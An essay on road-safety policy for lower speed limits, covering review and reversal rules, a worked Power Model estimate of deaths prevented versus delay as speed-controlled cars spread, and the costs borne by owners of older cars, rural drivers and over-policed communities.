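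The penalties for drivers caught by speed cameras have weakened. In 2023 Trafikverket noted that speeding fines had not changed since 2006 and asked the government to raise the legal maximum, then 4,000 kronor. It also wanted an inquiry into making the vehicle's owner pay for smaller offences, as in Finland and Switzerland. Swedish law requires the authorities to identify the driver, which is especially hard with motorcyclists.

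### A fixed review date

Every year, Sweden's Trafikverket publishes an analysis of deaths, injuries and measures such as speed compliance, and the heads of the main agencies discuss it at a public conference. The 2026 analysis found the country off course for its 2030 goals. But such a finding doesn't require any specific response, so the same warning can appear year after year.

The first full review of a new limit should come about three years after it takes effect, because earlier casualty figures are too uncertain. On that schedule, Ireland would review its default rural limit in early 2028. The law should specify in advance what officials will measure and which results would lead them to keep, extend or reverse the change. Otherwise each side can pick the figures that support its case, as happened with road deaths in Wales.

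If a lower limit has an expiry date, opponents can end it by delaying the vote to renew it. A limit with only a review date stays in force unless Parliament changes it, so supporters can ignore a bad result. Requiring a vote after the review would force both sides to act, though a government might still schedule the vote to suit the next election.

### Protection against quick reversal

A single ministerial rule undid many of New Zealand's lower speed limits. The two precedents are much harder to reverse. An American state that returned to a 0.10 percent alcohol limit would lose highway money again, and the European Parliament and the member governments must both agree to weaken an EU emission standard.

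Speed limits need to be easier to correct, because a limit that suits most streets will be wrong for some. Ireland's plan for national secondary roads is a possible model. The road safety minister, Seán Canney, said in 2025 that the cut from 100 to 80 km/h was "still proceeding" but needed a technical amendment. The amendment would let councils keep 100 km/h "only where clearly appropriate" under road safety standards. A council could then correct the limit on one road without reopening the national decision.

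A government could extend this principle by letting councils change the limit on a single road quickly, with published evidence, while requiring legislation to reverse the default. Raising a limit should not require stronger evidence than lowering it, or some limits would stay low after the reason for them had gone. But if exceptions were too easy to make, councils under pressure could grant so many that the default had little effect.

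### Lives and time in a mixed fleet

Suppose a town lowers its limit from 50 to 40 km/h. Before the change, all traffic averages 50. Afterwards, drivers of ordinary cars slow to an average of 47, while cars with speed control hold 40. If c is the share of traffic with speed control, the new mean speed is

V = 47(1 − c) + 40c

Under the Power Model with an exponent of 4, deaths fall to (V/50)⁴ of their previous level. If c is 0.3, for example, the mean speed is 44.9 km/h and deaths fall by 35 percent. The table also gives results for an exponent of 5.5. The second column assumes that 5 percent of traffic switches to controlled cars each year, starting when the limit falls.

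| Traffic with speed control | Years after the change | Fall in deaths, exponent 4 | Fall in deaths, exponent 5.5 | Extra time per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% | 29% | 5 seconds |
| 30% | 6 | 35% | 45% | 9 seconds |
| 50% | 10 | 43% | 54% | 11 seconds |
| All | 20 | 59% | 71% | 18 seconds |

On a 5 km trip, the average delay grows from 23 seconds to a minute and a half. The delay grows faster than the safety gain. With an exponent of 4, each death prevented requires about 45 percent more travel time in a fully controlled fleet than in one with no controlled cars. Someone who accepts the first few seconds of delay could therefore reasonably object to the full minute and a half.

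The calculation assumes that nobody overrides the control, that both groups of cars are otherwise equally dangerous, and that people drive as far as before. It leaves out any effect of controlled cars on the drivers behind them. It also applies the formula to the mean speed of all traffic. With 30 percent of cars controlled, this gives a 35 percent fall in risk, while calculating the risk for each group separately gives 33 percent. The last row is the least certain because it involves the largest drop in speed.

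Part of the gain would come from the speed control rather than the lower limit. If speeds in the town vary about as much as on Mill Road, the invented street, holding every car to the old limit of 50 km/h would lower the mean speed to about 46 km/h. That alone would prevent roughly a quarter of deaths.

#### What slow turnover costs

Cars last a long time, so most of the benefit arrives late. A town with ten road deaths a year would have 200 over twenty years. The lower limit would prevent 118 of them if every car had speed control from the first day, but about 84 if 5 percent of traffic switched each year. If the switch took thirty years instead of twenty, deaths would fall by 36 percent after a decade instead of 43 percent. If a third of drivers always turned the control off, deaths would never fall by more than 49 percent.

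Waiting for the technology would lead to even more deaths. A town that kept its 50 km/h limit until 70 percent of traffic had speed control would wait 14 years and prevent only about 33 deaths over the twenty years. Waiting would lead to fewer extra deaths if speed-controlled cars had already slowed traffic under the old limit. Even so, the share of cars with speed control is a poor reason to delay a cut that would save lives with the cars already on the road. Waiting for that share to rise makes more sense for a second step, such as going from 40 to 30 km/h without building speed humps.

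Governments could fit speed limiters to existing vehicles rather than wait for new ones to replace them. They could start with buses, taxis and their own fleets, which cover long distances in towns. New York has shown that this is practical for city vehicles. Fitting limiters to millions of private cars would be far more expensive, and many owners would resist.

### Who would bear the cost

#### Owners of older cars

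People on low incomes tend to drive older cars. After a limit falls, the owner of a new car with speed control could obey it with almost no effort, while the owner of a fifteen-year-old car would have to keep watching the speedometer and could be fined for a lapse. Higher fines, which Sweden's road authority wants, would make this disparity worse unless they depended on income, as Finland's do for serious speeding.

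New emission standards don't apply to old cars, but cities have added local rules that do. London charges drivers of the most polluting cars £12.50 a day and has paid some residents to scrap theirs. A similar charge for cars without speed control would get them replaced sooner, but at the expense of people who can least afford a replacement. Cheap speed-warning devices and a period of warnings before fines would be gentler. Lowering the limit only for cars with speed control would avoid this expense but give people a reason to keep their old cars.

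Lower limits would make people without cars safer, with little downside for them. These people are often poor, so keeping limits high to protect low-income drivers would leave other low-income people exposed to faster traffic.

#### Rural drivers

Ireland made the reduction from 80 to 60 km/h compulsory on rural local roads but let towns choose whether to lower their limits. A driver who had averaged 80 km/h over 30 km of local roads would need another seven and a half minutes at 60. Many of these roads are too narrow and winding to drive at 80, so the usual delay is probably much shorter.

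Sweden generally allows more than 80 km/h on rural roads only where oncoming traffic is separated, so drivers who lose a higher limit can regain it if a median barrier is built. But Trafikverket's *Prognoser trafiksäkerhetsutveckling* assumes only about 100 km of new median barriers a year until 2029. Publishing a date for each road would at least tell residents how long they would have to wait. On the quietest roads, a barrier may never be worth its cost, and residents' journeys would then stay longer permanently.

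#### People who already face more policing

If Mill Road's limit fell to 20 mph and drivers did not slow down, police could lawfully stop almost any driver they chose. In 2020, Emma Pierson and colleagues analysed nearly 100 million American traffic stops and found evidence of racial bias in whom police stopped. Black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark, when a driver's race is harder to see.

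Cameras remove the officer's discretion, but they don't remove every disparity. In 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that households in mostly Black and Hispanic parts of Chicago received camera tickets at about twice the rate of households in white areas. Many of the cameras stood on wide roads that encourage speeding. A city with this problem should narrow those roads before it lowers the limit, and send warnings before fines. Speed control in the car would eventually make most stops for speeding unnecessary, but it would reach neighbourhoods with older cars last.
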